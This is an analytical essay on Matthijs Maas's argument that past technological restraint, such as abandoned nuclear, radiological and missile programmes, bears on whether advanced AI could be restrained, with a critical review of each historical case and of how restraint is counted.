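# Matthijs Maas on technological restraint as a precedent for AI

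## What Maas argues and what he does not claim

Matthijs Maas, a researcher on the law and governance of artificial intelligence, defines technological restraint as a decision to refrain indefinitely from developing a technology, or at least from deploying it. He has collected historical examples of such decisions to consider whether the world could refrain from building advanced AI if it were too dangerous to build. He thinks many people who take the danger seriously are somewhat too sure that the world could not. States and companies have delayed, dropped or never started many technologies that looked valuable, including some that contemporaries regarded as inevitable, and Maas treats this as evidence about AI.

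Maas makes the argument mainly in *Paths Untaken*, a short essay that the legal academic forum Verfassungsblog published on 9 August 2022 as part of a debate on longtermism and the law. Longtermism is the view that our decisions now should give heavy weight to the far future and the very many people who may live in it.

### Publication and later work

A day after the essay came out, Maas posted a lightly edited version on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site with many readers who work on risks from AI. There he called it an initial primer on an ongoing research project, warned that many of the case studies needed more analysis, and linked to a working list of cases, which has grown to about 160. He also added disclaimers blunter than anything in the original.

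In June 2023 the legal scholar John Danaher interviewed Maas for the podcast episode *Can we pause AI Development?*, and they discussed several of the cases. Maas was then at the Legal Priorities Project, with an affiliation at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. That November he published *Advanced AI governance* (2023), a literature review with nearly 800 footnotes and two entries on restraint. One covers technologies that regulation, public opposition or historical accident slowed or stopped, such as nuclear power and genetically modified crops. The other covers cancelled weapon systems. Maas lists it under the successes of governance, although the causes he names include institutional infighting as well as treaty commitments. Infighting is an unusual thing to count as a governance success, but it fits the project, which covers any way a tempting technology failed to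 arrive, whether or not anyone involved was trying to make the world safer.

Maas had promised a longer treatment of restraint as part of *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance* (2022), a series comparing fifteen approaches, including one he called "Containing". The series stopped after its second post, *Components of strategic clarity*. When a reader asked about the rest, Maas replied that it would probably take the form of a long report, then in draft. That report does not seem to have come out. The Institute for Law & AI's staff page lists him as a Senior Research Fellow there and an associate fellow of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The recent publications it lists concern law-following AI, treaty-following AI and global institutions. The page includes only a selection of his work, so the absence of anything on restraint is weak evidence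 that he has not published more on it.

His 2025 book, *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, starts, like the essay, from the view that AI's trajectory is "not preordained", but it is about how to design institutions for a technology that does get built. Two of the favourite footnotes he picks out in a joking self-interview, *Infrequently asked questions about my new book*, return to the essay's theme. One is about whether the Soviet Union would have built a thermonuclear bomb even if the United States had not. The other is about the Liao and Xixia empires, whose embargo kept good warhorses out of Northern Song China. He also mentions a contract with Cambridge University Press for a next book but doesn't give its subject. For now, the 2022 essay is the only place to assess the argument in writing.

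### Restraint, delay and containment

The word "indefinitely" in Maas's definition helps distinguish restraint from delay. A delay is any case of a technology arriving later than it could have, whether or not anyone intended it. Weavers worked for about five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733, and Maas's explanation is that no one had noticed an easy improvement. Restraint requires someone to have considered the technology and held back. It can turn into delay after the fact, when a government that has renounced a weapon changes its mind ten years later.

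Maas discusses both delay and restraint, and the distinction matters because most current proposals for AI are for delay. His 2023 review lists temporary pauses on training large systems separately from permanent moratoria on developing some forms of advanced AI, and only the moratoria would be restraint in the strict sense. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, reported in June 2026 that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed an international body with authority to slow frontier development when needed. That is a proposal for delay, since slowing development is compatible with eventually building the technology.

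Restraint can be unilateral, when one state or company decides alone, or coordinated, when several agree on it, usually by treaty. Maas uses "containment" a little loosely for the strategy of preventing advanced AI from being built. In the essay, he associates it with giving up certain forms of AI permanently, while his slogan for it in *Strategic Perspectives* is to coordinate so that the technology "is delayed or never built".

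Relinquishment is an older word for much the same idea. The computer scientist Bill Joy used it in his 2000 essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", about the dangers he expected from the technologies of the coming century, including AI. Joy did not believe that people could build adequate shields against these dangers, so the only alternative he saw was, as quoted in *Paths Untaken*, "relinquishment: to limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous". His model was twentieth-century arms control, particularly the efforts to restrict nuclear and biological weapons. Maas considers Joy's picture of the risks outdated in some respects, but thinks that Joy asked a good question which later writers mostly neglected. Maas wants to know whether we could relinquish dangerous technologies, whereas Joy was arguing that we ought to.

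### Why restraint looks impossible

Two reasons come up again and again. The first is competition. Whoever builds a powerful technology gains wealth or military strength from it, so each actor has a motive to go ahead even at some risk. The second reason given is that if campaigners persuaded the most conscientious laboratory in the world to stop, they would make matters worse, because its rivals would carry on and the technology would still arrive, in the hands of people who care less about safety.

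Together these seem to rule out both unilateral and collective restraint. Unilateral restraint fails because the advantages of AI are too large to forgo and forgoing them alone achieves nothing. Collective restraint would require a treaty covering a technology that is valuable, has civilian as well as military uses, and changes quickly. States would have to negotiate, monitor and enforce the ban, and such agreements have a mixed record of holding back competition between great powers.

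The two reasons call for different kinds of historical evidence, which Maas does not mention. Examples of actors who gave up something they had good reason to want are enough to answer the worry about competition. Answering the worry about less careful rivals requires cases where one actor held back and nobody else went ahead. Maas lists the Soviet Union's abandonment of OGAS, a planned national computer network, as a case of a state giving up an early internet. This may be a fair example for the first worry, but it doesn't help with the second, because the Americans built their own network.

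### Whether to want it

Longtermists were among the first to call advanced AI a threat to humanity's survival, but most of them have not supported never building it. Maas gives their reasons. AI that reliably acts on human values ("aligned" AI) could bring enormous scientific progress and wealth. It might also be needed for survival, because humanity faces other catastrophic risks and may not manage them unaided. On some moral views, AI systems could have moral standing or value of their own, so a future without them would lack something good. The usual longtermist position has therefore been that advanced AI should be built eventually, and safely.

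Maas names one condition that would reverse this. If safe alignment is "astronomically unlikely", even a longtermist might prefer to give up the technology, or certain forms of it, permanently. The more pessimistic they are about alignment, the stronger that preference should be.

Some simple arithmetic, which is not in the essay, suggests why the bar would be so high. Let *p* be the chance that alignment succeeds, *G* the value of a long future with aligned AI, and *N* the value of a future without advanced AI, and count a catastrophe as zero. Building is then better than never building if *pG* is greater than *N*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *N/G*. On this reckoning, someone who thinks aligned AI would make the future a thousand times better should build at any chance of success above one in a thousand, while someone who thinks it would make the future twice as good should refuse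 if the chance is below one half. The large stakes that make longtermists worry about AI therefore also make permanent restraint hard for them to justify.

Most of this does not apply to delay. The comparison treats *p* as fixed, but if more years of research would raise it, waiting can be better than building now or never building. The case for permanent restraint holds only if *p* is very low and stays low. This is probably why Maas, who defines restraint as indefinite, also talks so much about slowing down until there is overwhelming evidence that someone can align the technology and keep it under control.

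### The argument in outline

The essay is discursive and does not number its steps. Set out in order, they come to something like this:

1. States and companies have repeatedly delayed, abandoned or declined to build technologies that looked strategically promising, including some that many people at the time thought inevitable.
2. In at least some of these cases the reason was not that the technology was unworkable or too expensive. Fear of the risks, treaty commitments, public pressure, diplomatic haggling or a quarrel between institutions played a decisive part.
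3. The cases we know of understate how often this has happened, because unbuilt technologies are easy to forget and easy to misread as duds.
4. A forecast about AI should take in how often people have held back comparable technologies (the outside view) as well as the particulars of AI (the inside view).
5. AI lacks several features that made past restraint easier, but the record still has some bearing on it.

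Maas concludes that we should be less pessimistic about restraining advanced AI than its competitive incentives, or the arms control failures people remember, would suggest. For his audience of lawyers, the practical implication is that it is worth finding out which legal and political measures might bring about restraint.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. If none of the technologies on the list had worked, the first premise would still be true but would have no bearing on AI, which plainly works. Maas grants that some of the actors stopped because they judged the technology unviable, too costly or redundant, and he finds genuine concern about risks, treaties, international standing or public opinion only "in a few cases". The third premise is less essential, since the argument would still hold without it, though with a shorter list. The fifth is a concession, and Maas assumes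 its second half more than he defends it.

He also makes a stronger claim, that the record of restraint is better than rational self-interest would predict and better than people at the time often expected. This is harder to establish than a tally of cancelled projects because it requires knowing what was in each actor's interest, and historians disagree about that for nearly every Cold War weapon programme.

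Maas's conclusion is comparative. He gives no probability that restraint would succeed, either before or after looking at the history, so a reader could accept all five premises and go from very pessimistic to slightly less so. Maas would probably not object, since his summary for the forum version says that the evidence should make us "slightly more optimistic".

### What Maas disclaims

Maas opens the forum version by saying that his analysis does not show that restraint on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across the whole range of mental work) is desirable at present, that it would be easy, that it would be wise given its consequences, or that it compares well with other strategies for governing AI. He adds that he does not yet think restraint is warranted. In the last paragraph, he writes that restraint may not (yet) be desirable, while the same sentence in the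 Verfassungsblog version has no "yet".

Maas's essay acknowledges that restraining AI would be difficult. Past unilateral restraint was helped by conditions such as a long and uncertain development path with no profitable products along the way, a single institution in charge of the technology, or public aversion to it. Maas judges these conditions absent or weaker for AI, and says the same of the features that made coordinated weapons bans possible. He writes that the history is no blueprint for a reliable policy. His later review lists failures alongside the cancelled bombs, among them the Baruch Plan for world control of nuclear weapons and the 1920s attempt to put aviation under international control.

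Maas compared restraint with the alternatives in a comment under *Strategic Perspectives*, which he put behind a spoiler warning to avoid anchoring his readers. By default he favoured a portfolio of more research, better alignment tools for existing systems, good precedents in today's regulation, and flexible institutions. He would switch to containment only if the chance of successful alignment were extremely low. He described this view as weakly held, and said he was wary of far-reaching measures that are hard to reverse, including containment, when so much is unknown. *Analysis of global AI governance strategies*, which compares a global moratorium, cooperative development, and a race for strategic advantage, also finds that the best strategy depends on the difficulty of alignment and the time available.

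Maas wanted somebody to study containment properly, since in 2022 hardly anyone had. The essay ends by calling restraint "a key backup strategy", for use if slowing or stopping AI ever becomes necessary. In a comment, Maas partly acknowledges a difficulty with such a backup, which is that many of the strategies on his list drop out or look much harder to act on if advanced AI is very close.

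## The historical cases, and how well they hold up

Maas's essay covers most of its cases in a clause or two, but specialists have written articles and books about some of them. They generally agree with Maas that somebody stopped, but they tend to give more mundane explanations than fear or principle. Often the weapon was awkward to use, or something else did the job better.

### The longlist

The working list of about 160 cases is an initial collection of candidates. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, Maas wrote that the project covers unilateral and coordinated restraint as well as restraint imposed by outsiders. Maas also rates how strong the restraint was in each case and how far the case applies to advanced AI, and describes these ratings as subjective.

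The essay on Verfassungsblog divides a smaller selection into delays and deliberate abandonments. It gives six causes of delay:

- Nobody noticed an easy improvement, as with the flying shuttle.
- Inventors and investors were unsure whether the technology was legal, as with mechanised sawmills in England.
- Local culture favoured something else. Maas's example is the early electric car, which lost out in the United States because drivers thought petrol cars more masculine and wanted to go touring.
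- A government decided against the technology. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled Japan from 1603 to 1868, supposedly banned firearms for 250 years.
- Politicians or officials fought among themselves, which held up India's nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union's first intercontinental missiles.
- Earlier choices had already drawn money and attention elsewhere. Neural networks may have lost decades this way to a "hardware lottery", in which the research approach that suits the available hardware wins.

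In several of these cases nobody turned the technology down, so they tell us little about restraint.

The abandonments are mostly military. They include exotic American systems for delivering nuclear weapons, space-based missile defences, radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and most national nuclear weapons programmes. The civilian entries include OGAS and the French hovertrain, which Maas says failed because of conflicts of interest within the state elite. The list also includes an AI project, DARPA's ten-year initiative to build "machines that think". The Pentagon research agency ended it in the early 1990s and moved the money to more applied computing, such as modelling nuclear explosions.

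Some of the entries look doubtful even at a glance. Maas says that treaties ended the weather control programmes of the Vietnam era. But the United States stopped seeding clouds over the Ho Chi Minh Trail in 1972, after journalists exposed the operation, and the treaty against hostile weather modification opened for signature only in 1977. The treaty cannot have ended the cloud seeding, though it may have discouraged anyone from starting again.

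Biological weapons are a poor fit for a different reason. The groups Maas describes wanted the weapons but had trouble making them, so these cases don't show restraint. In the 2023 literature review, he writes that the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes, and that of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, lacked hands-on knowledge that published science doesn't convey, and that their organisations worked badly.

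### Abandoned nuclear weapons programmes

Nuclear weapons programmes are the largest group of cases and probably the best known. Maas says that states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 programmes they undertook or considered. Bleek's *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (2017) counts 31 countries that at least explored nuclear weapons, 17 that launched a weapons programme, and 10 that acquired deliverable weapons. One of the two institutes that published the paper gives the second figure as 16 in its summary.

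Of the 31 states that considered nuclear weapons, 21 never got a bomb, so Maas's "majority" is right. But it depends heavily on the word "considered", because 14 of the 21 never got beyond exploring the idea. Most states that launched a programme, ten of 17, got a bomb. Maas also refers in his abstract to "dozens of voluntarily cancelled" programmes, which is too strong given these numbers. Some of the 21 also did not stop voluntarily. Inspectors dismantled Iraq's programme after the 1991 Gulf War, and Israeli aircraft destroyed Syria's reactor in 2007.

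Governments could expect nuclear weapons to bring security against stronger neighbours, and often prestige as well. People disagree about why so many governments passed them up. Knox and Squassoni (2021) report that most observers consider the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 pivotal. The treaty had been joined by 57 states by the end of 1970 and now has 191 parties. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes a tacit partnership between the United States and the Soviet Union, which both wanted to limit the spread of the weapons and began serious negotiations in 1965.

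The treaty was weak at first. As Asterisk notes, it had no effective verification, and France and China refused to join. So did Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa, all of which had active weapons programmes. Since the treaty initially lacked the states most likely to build a bomb, it can't be the only reason nuclear weapons didn't spread further, although Argentina, Brazil and South Africa joined in the 1990s. *States' motivations to acquire or forgo nuclear weapons*, a study from the Dutch institute Clingendael, concludes that academics and policymakers still don't know exactly why states start such programmes or refrain from them.

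South Africa is the most striking case because it built half a dozen nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, in *South Africa: Why Countries Acquire and Abandon Nuclear Bombs*, the apartheid government wanted them at least partly to counter threats from its neighbours after Angola and Mozambique became independent in 1975. Its leaders had not expected the bombs to prolong the country's isolation. When they gave the bombs up, around 1990, the Cold War was ending, Cuban troops were leaving Angola, and the government wanted to rejoin the international community. Concern for international standing clearly mattered, but so did the reduced threat.

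The nuclear record supports one of Maas's stronger claims, that restraint has gone better than people expected. In the 1960s the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, thought eight more states might have the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Only China and Israel did. India tested a device in 1974 and South Africa built its weapons later, while the other four never built any. The restraint has mostly lasted. The clearest failure is North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and first tested a bomb in 2006.

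### Radiological "death dust"

Radiological weapons scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. In the 1940s they seemed to be a cheap way to kill people across a city or make ground impassable to an army. In May 1941, a US government committee listed them as one of three military uses of atomic fission, and a science fiction magazine published Robert Heinlein's story about them.

Maas correctly says that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned radiological weapons. *Death Dust* (Potter, Bidgood and colleagues), the first comparative history of the subject, adds Iraq and, on thinner evidence, Egypt. The United States, the Soviet Union and Iraq tested devices, but none of the five countries deployed one.

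The American programme lacked a patron at the top of government and a convincing military mission. Morgan Kaplan's interview with three of the historians, also titled *Death Dust*, describes a production problem as well. The Americans had chosen tantalum-182 as their radioactive material but had no dedicated plant to make it, because plutonium for nuclear bombs took priority. Tantalum-182 loses half its radioactivity in about four months, so any stockpile would have needed constant renewal. The programme lost the competition for money to chemical and nuclear weapons.

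The Soviet effort began in 1947 and lasted about a decade. It faded as it lost its senior advocates and as chemical and nuclear weapons looked more useful. Potter and colleagues mention health and safety among the reasons but give them less weight. British interest more or less ended when Britain tested a nuclear bomb in October 1952.

Three governments dropped a horrible weapon mainly because they had acquired better ones, including a far more destructive one, so it is hard to attribute their restraint to fear or principle. A treaty didn't stop them either. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted a ban in the late 1970s, some twenty years after both had given up the weapons, and never won enough international support for it. The restraint has held so far, although Russia has been developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, whose reported purpose includes spreading radioactive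 contamination along a coast.

### Teller's 10-gigaton bomb

In July 1954 the physicist Edward Teller, one of the inventors of the hydrogen bomb, told a secret meeting of advisers to the US Atomic Energy Commission about two new bomb designs. The largest American test up to then had yielded 15 megatons, equivalent to 15 million tons of TNT. The first design, Gnomon, would yield 1,000 megatons and set off the second, Sundial, which would yield 10,000 megatons.

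*In Search of a Bigger Boom* (Wellerstein, 2012), a historian's account of that meeting, compares Sundial's yield to that of 670,000 Hiroshima bombs, the figure Maas uses. One adviser was shocked and said the weapon would contaminate the earth. The committee's chairman, I. I. Rabi, called the proposal an advertising stunt.

Maas says the plans stayed on the drawing board. That is true of Sundial, but Wellerstein (2021) found in *An unearthly spectacle* that Teller's laboratory at Livermore worked on Gnomon for several more years and planned to test a prototype in 1956. The test never took place. In 1958 the head of the Air Force asked for a study of bombs between 100 and 1,000 megatons. His staff thought a 1,000-megaton weapon might be feasible but not desirable, because lethal radioactivity might drift beyond the enemy's borders and the weapon might be impossible to test. The Air Force then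 put off taking a position.

Very large bombs are also inefficient. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows with the cube root of the yield *Y*, so the area destroyed grows as *Y*^(2/3). A bomb with ten times the yield destroys about 4.6 times the area. A bomb's weight grows roughly in proportion to its yield, so ten 10-megaton bombs weigh about as much as one 100-megaton bomb, but they can devastate more than twice the area and are much easier to fit on aircraft and missiles.

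Even so, interest in superbombs revived after the Soviet Union tested a 50-megaton bomb in October 1961. In March 1963 McNamara set a formal requirement for the biggest bomb that a B-52 could carry. By then the United States was negotiating a treaty to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Bombs that large could not be tested underground, so President Kennedy had to choose between them and the treaty, and he chose the treaty. This is better evidence for Maas than the Sundial story, because a diplomatic commitment ruled out a weapon that the military had asked for.

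The commitment required little sacrifice, however. Military leaders had assurances that the laboratories could build a 50-megaton bomb without testing it, and smaller warheads soon became the norm. Wellerstein concludes that the superpowers passed over the giant bombs because they were harder to use and had come to symbolise the absurdity of the arms race, rather than because their size put anyone off. The American stockpile peaked in 1960 at about 20,000 megatons, the combined yield of two Sundials, divided among smaller weapons.

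### Tokugawa guns

The story that Japan gave up the gun comes largely from Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, whose short 1979 book offered it as a hopeful precedent for nuclear disarmament. In Perrin's telling, the Japanese copied Portuguese muskets in the 1540s, made and used them on a scale that few European armies could match, and then went back to the sword. The shoguns brought gunmaking under central control from 1607 and ordered fewer and fewer guns.

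Historians of Japan have corrected nearly every part of this account. The shogunate licensed gunsmiths, restricted who could own a gun and for what purpose, and from the late seventeenth century made villages register their guns, but it never banned firearms. The lords' armies kept their musketeers. The historian David Howell finds that farmers in Tokugawa villages owned many guns, mostly to drive boar and deer off their crops.

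Japanese gun design did stand still. Soldiers still carried matchlocks in the 1850s, long after European armies had replaced them. A government that feared rebellion had reason to welcome this, but two centuries without a major war are probably enough to explain it. After American warships arrived in 1853 and made foreign attack a real possibility, Japanese lords rearmed within a few years. The case suggests that states can do without better weapons for a long time if nobody threatens them, which is a much weaker lesson than the one Perrin draws.

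### Copper needles and electric cars

Project West Ford was an American military plan to put a belt of tiny copper needles around the earth. Radio signals would bounce off the belt, so the armed forces could still communicate if an enemy cut the undersea cables or disturbed the ionosphere, the natural layer that reflects radio waves. Maas lists it as a technology the United States abandoned.

The Americans did put the needles in orbit. The first attempt, in 1961, failed because the needles did not disperse. In May 1963 a second launch released some 480 million of them, and engineers used the belt to send messages between California and Massachusetts. Astronomers in several countries had protested that it would interfere with their observations, and the Soviet Union had also complained. But communications satellites already did the job much better by then, so the military had little reason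 to pay for a permanent belt. The protests may have made it easier to drop the idea. West Ford is a weak example of restraint, though, because the United States went ahead with the experiment over the objections and stopped when it had something better.

Maas classifies the electric car as a case of delay, and the dispute is over what caused it. Around 1900, electric cars sold about as well as petrol ones in the United States. A reader of the forum version found it deeply implausible that ideas about masculinity had decided the outcome, and pointed to batteries, whose energy density rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone. Another reader replied that the two explanations are hard to separate, since electric cars seemed feminine partly because they made shorter journeys and did not need cranking by hand.

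The reply is fair, but I still think batteries mattered most. Cadillac introduced an electric starter in 1912, which made petrol cars easier for everyone to drive by removing the need for cranking. If image had been the main obstacle, electric cars should have found a large market among drivers who didn't care about it. They came back a century later, once lithium-ion batteries had made long journeys practical, and by 2024 they and plug-in hybrids made up about a fifth of new cars sold worldwide.

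### Two abandonments that did not last

Maas credits concerns over risks and treaty commitments for the American decisions not to pursue nuclear-powered cruise missiles and space-based missile defences, but both technologies are now being developed again.

Project Pluto was a nuclear-powered missile that Livermore began developing in 1957. An unshielded reactor would heat the incoming air to drive the engine, so the missile could fly very long distances at low altitude, trailing some radioactivity. The engine worked in a ground test in Nevada in 1964, but the Pentagon cancelled the project weeks later, though no treaty forbade it. Officials did worry about where they could safely test the missile and about flying it over allies. But by then there were intercontinental ballistic missiles, which were faster, cheaper and harder to stop.

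In 2018 Russia announced a similar missile, the Burevestnik, which it said was meant to get past American missile defences. In October 2025 Russia's chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, told President Putin that one had flown 14,000 kilometres in about fifteen hours, and Putin ordered preparations to put it into service. The American decision to abandon such missiles did not bind other countries, and the restraint lasted half a century, until Russia found a use for them.

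The space-based defences came out of President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative in the 1980s. Project Excalibur would have used a nuclear explosion to power X-ray lasers, and Zenith Star was a chemical laser in orbit. Brilliant Pebbles, the most practical of the three, would have put thousands of small interceptors in orbit to ram enemy missiles. The Clinton administration ended that programme in 1993.

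The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 did prohibit space-based interceptors, so Maas has a point. But the United States left the treaty in 2002 and still deployed none over the next two decades, which suggests that cost and the disappearance of the Soviet threat mattered at least as much. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the development of space-based interceptors as part of a missile shield later named Golden Dome. He put the price of the whole system at $175 billion. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the interceptors alone could cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over twenty years, and noted that cheaper rocket launches had brought the cost down considerably.

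Restraint that rests on cost is fragile because it ends when the technology gets cheaper or a new threat makes the expense look worthwhile, even if nobody has changed their mind about the risks.

### The cases sorted by cause

The table leaves out Japanese firearms because there was no ban to explain. Moral concern and fear of the risks contributed to several of the other cases, but neither was clearly the main cause in any of them. Infighting was not the main cause in any of the cases examined, so that row uses Maas's own examples.

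| Main cause | Cases | Has it lasted? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk or norms | None clearly; a lesser factor for superbombs, Project Pluto and South Africa's bombs | |
| Treaty | Nuclear weapons programmes, though historians dispute how much the treaty did | Mostly |
| Cost or unviability | Teller's 10-gigaton bomb, with the test ban closing off smaller superbombs | Yes |
| | Early electric cars | No, better batteries revived them |
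| | Space-based interceptors, with a treaty helping until 2002 | No, the United States resumed development in 2025 |
| Redundancy | Radiological weapons | So far |
| | Project West Ford | Yes, after the needles had flown |
| | Nuclear-powered cruise missiles | No, Russia is building one |
| Infighting | OGAS and the French hovertrain, on Maas's account | Other networks and fast trains took their place |

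## Why restraint may be undercounted, and the case against

In the Verfassungsblog essay, Maas argues that anyone looking back over the history of technology will miss many cases of restraint and misread the motives behind others. This would help explain why a search for restraint based on fear or principle finds so little of it.

### How restraint drops out of the record

People remember new weapons and failed treaties because both do visible damage. A weapon that nobody built leaves only some documents, which may not be public, and gets at most a brief mention. Sometimes nobody now realises the technology was ever an option, because it is so absent from modern life.

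Maas also thinks people misjudge the cases they do know about. When a technology was never built, they assume that it could never have worked, and that the government would otherwise have raced to build it. If the government in fact stopped because of the risks or a treaty, they have mistaken restraint for good engineering judgement. So we may underestimate both how often restraint happens and how often risk, law or reputation was the reason. The mistake about reasons matters more to Maas's audience, because lawyers can influence a government's treaty commitments but not whether a technology works.

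Restraint can also be overcounted. Readers believed for decades that Japan had given up the gun, partly because the story was so hopeful. Secrecy can hide development as well as restraint. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, gives an example in *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*. The Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons but went on developing them. A historian counting cases in 1976 might well have listed the Soviet programme as a success for restraint.

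### The comparison with anthropic shadow

Maas compares this bias to "anthropic shadow", an idea from research on extinction risks that he does not explain. Suppose the inhabitants of a planet estimate how often disasters wipe out intelligent life by looking at their own past. However common such disasters are, the inhabitants will find none since their species appeared, because nobody would be left to look if one had happened. Survivors therefore tend to underestimate the danger.

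In both cases the outcome affects what evidence people can see. A catastrophe that kills everyone on a planet leaves no witnesses, but historians can find archival records of a bomb that was never built, as Wellerstein did with Gnomon. More research can therefore reduce the undercounting of restraint.

The comparison also creates a problem for Maas, because our history cannot include a failure of restraint that killed everyone. Nobody would have survived to record it. This effect, called anthropic shadow, may make restraint of the most dangerous technologies seem more reliable than it is.

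### A worked example

Maas worries that restraint is undercounted because many technologies that were never built are missing from the historical record. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose inventors and officials propose 100 technologies, of which 70 get built and 30 don't. If historians know about all 70 but have records of only ten of the other 30, they see ten cases of restraint among 80 technologies, or 12.5%, when the true figure is 30%.

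Now suppose that 20 of the 30 unbuilt technologies could never have worked. Declining to build something impossible is not restraint, so those 20 should not count. Of the 80 viable technologies that remain, ten went unbuilt, which makes the rate 12.5% again. The two corrections cancel, so the historians who made neither got the right rate by luck.

More generally, let *B* be the number of technologies built and *U* the number unbuilt. Let *r* be the share of the unbuilt ones that historians know about, and *v* the share that were viable. Historians would calculate a rate of restraint of *rU*/(*B* + *rU*), while the true rate among viable technologies is *vU*/(*B* + *vU*). They therefore undercount restraint only when *r* is less than *v*. If 20 of the 30 unbuilt technologies had been viable, the true rate would be 20 in 90, or 22%, and Maas would be right. If only three had been viable, it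 would be 3 in 73, or 4%, and the historians would have overcounted. Maas doesn't estimate either share.

His point about misjudged motives would lower the observed figure further. If historians wrongly dismissed five of their ten recorded cases as duds, they would count only 5 in 75, or under 7%.

Even a correct count of viable technologies would not be enough to estimate the rate that matters for AI. A government may drop a workable weapon because it has a better one, as happened with radiological weapons. If only three of the ten viable projects in the example ended because of risk, law or reputation, that rate is 3 in 80. Finding another ten forgotten projects would do little to improve the estimate unless someone also found out why each one stopped.

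A more basic limitation of Maas's longlist is that it has no denominator, because Maas chose its entries on the basis that the technology came late or was given up. If the 160 or so cases came from 320 comparable proposals, half ended this way, and if they came from 16,000, one in a hundred did. The list is enough to refute the claim that restraint never happens, but it doesn't provide the frequency needed for an outside view. Bleek's survey of nuclear programmes comes closer to providing one because it starts from the states that considered a bomb, but it covers only one technology.

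It is also unclear which proposals to count when calculating the rate of restraint. Heninger points out that most technologies never face a ban, but most, like ballpoint pens, do not frighten anyone. Bans and heavy regulation are common for weapons of mass destruction and some medical research, and sometimes they work. Counting only frightening technologies would probably give a higher rate of restraint, but nobody seems to have done this.

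### AI Impacts' stricter test

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a narrower definition than Maas. An actor must have had reason to expect substantial gains from a technology but passed it up because of harms that would not fall directly on that actor. Projects dropped for cost, redundancy or infighting do not qualify. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists Project Excalibur, one of Maas's examples, under a separate heading for other apparent failures to pursue self-interest. The group has not investigated the case. Heninger has studied three cases that seemed to qualify.

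One is stratospheric geoengineering, which means spraying aerosols into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the worldwide benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Until 2006 the subject was taboo among climate scientists, who published one or two papers a year on it. Then the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo, and by 2009 there were more than 50 a year. Scientists tried to run two outdoor experiments between 2010 and early 2023, but neither took place, partly because environmental groups campaigned against them. The norm has been breached at least once on a small scale, when a startup, Make Sunsets, launched balloons of sulphur dioxide over Baja California in April 2022, according to Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley’s Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet’s Thermostat*.

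Only some countries have restrained nuclear power. France gets about 70% of its electricity from it. AI Impacts' companion study recounts that in the United States, reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s because regulators kept tightening the safety rules. Heninger estimates that moving a fifth of American electricity from coal to more sensibly regulated nuclear power would save $16 billion a year and prevent about 20,000 premature deaths a year from air pollution. But coal is a favorable comparison for nuclear power. If nuclear power instead replaced natural gas, which by 2022 generated twice as much American electricity as coal, the direct saving would be marginal and the number of deaths prevented would fall to about 2,000 a year.

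The German figures are firmer because economists have studied the actual closures. Shutting half the country's reactors added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs, $1.8 billion in climate damage and 1,100 deaths, while avoiding $0.2 billion in waste and accident risk. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum after Chernobyl, and 94% of voters rejected new reactors in 2011 after Fukushima.

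The remaining case is the vaccine challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to find out sooner whether a vaccine works. AI Impacts estimates that not using such trials for Covid-19 lost $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (Korzekwa, 2023), a summary of the three studies, is more cautious, saying the trials could have saved "many thousands of lives" and delivered vaccines more than a month earlier. Both attribute the decision not to use them to the incentives of the ethics boards that approve medical research, which take the blame if a trial goes badly but get little credit if it goes well.

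The restraint on challenge trials is only partial. PharmaVoice reports that researchers start about 30 a year, 2% of infectious disease studies, and Asimov Press' *Deliberate Dysentery* calls such trials indispensable to the development of the R21 malaria vaccine. Heninger's remark that regulation has almost eliminated these trials is too strong.

The figures in all three cases are mostly gains to society, which Korzekwa regards as the biggest reason to doubt that anyone resisted much temptation. It is not clear that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more by finishing a vaccine two months earlier. Cleaner air is worth a great deal to the public, but a power company can't charge for it. Heninger thinks a large country might gain about $10 billion a year from geoengineering, at most a hundredth of the worldwide benefit. A coastal city would do as well or better by building levees. Actors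 did forgo something in each case, but much less than the headline figures.

The studies do support Maas on another point. Opponents of geoengineering experiments say that nobody has shown the technique to be safe, but showing that would require experiments. Nuclear power stayed expensive partly because companies built too few plants to learn how to make them cheaper. Early restraint can therefore make a technology look unviable later, and a historian who sees only the poor performance will not count it as a case of restraint.

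### The determinist case

Technological determinists think that technologies arrive once they are possible and valuable, whatever anyone decides. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" regardless of its choices. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work.

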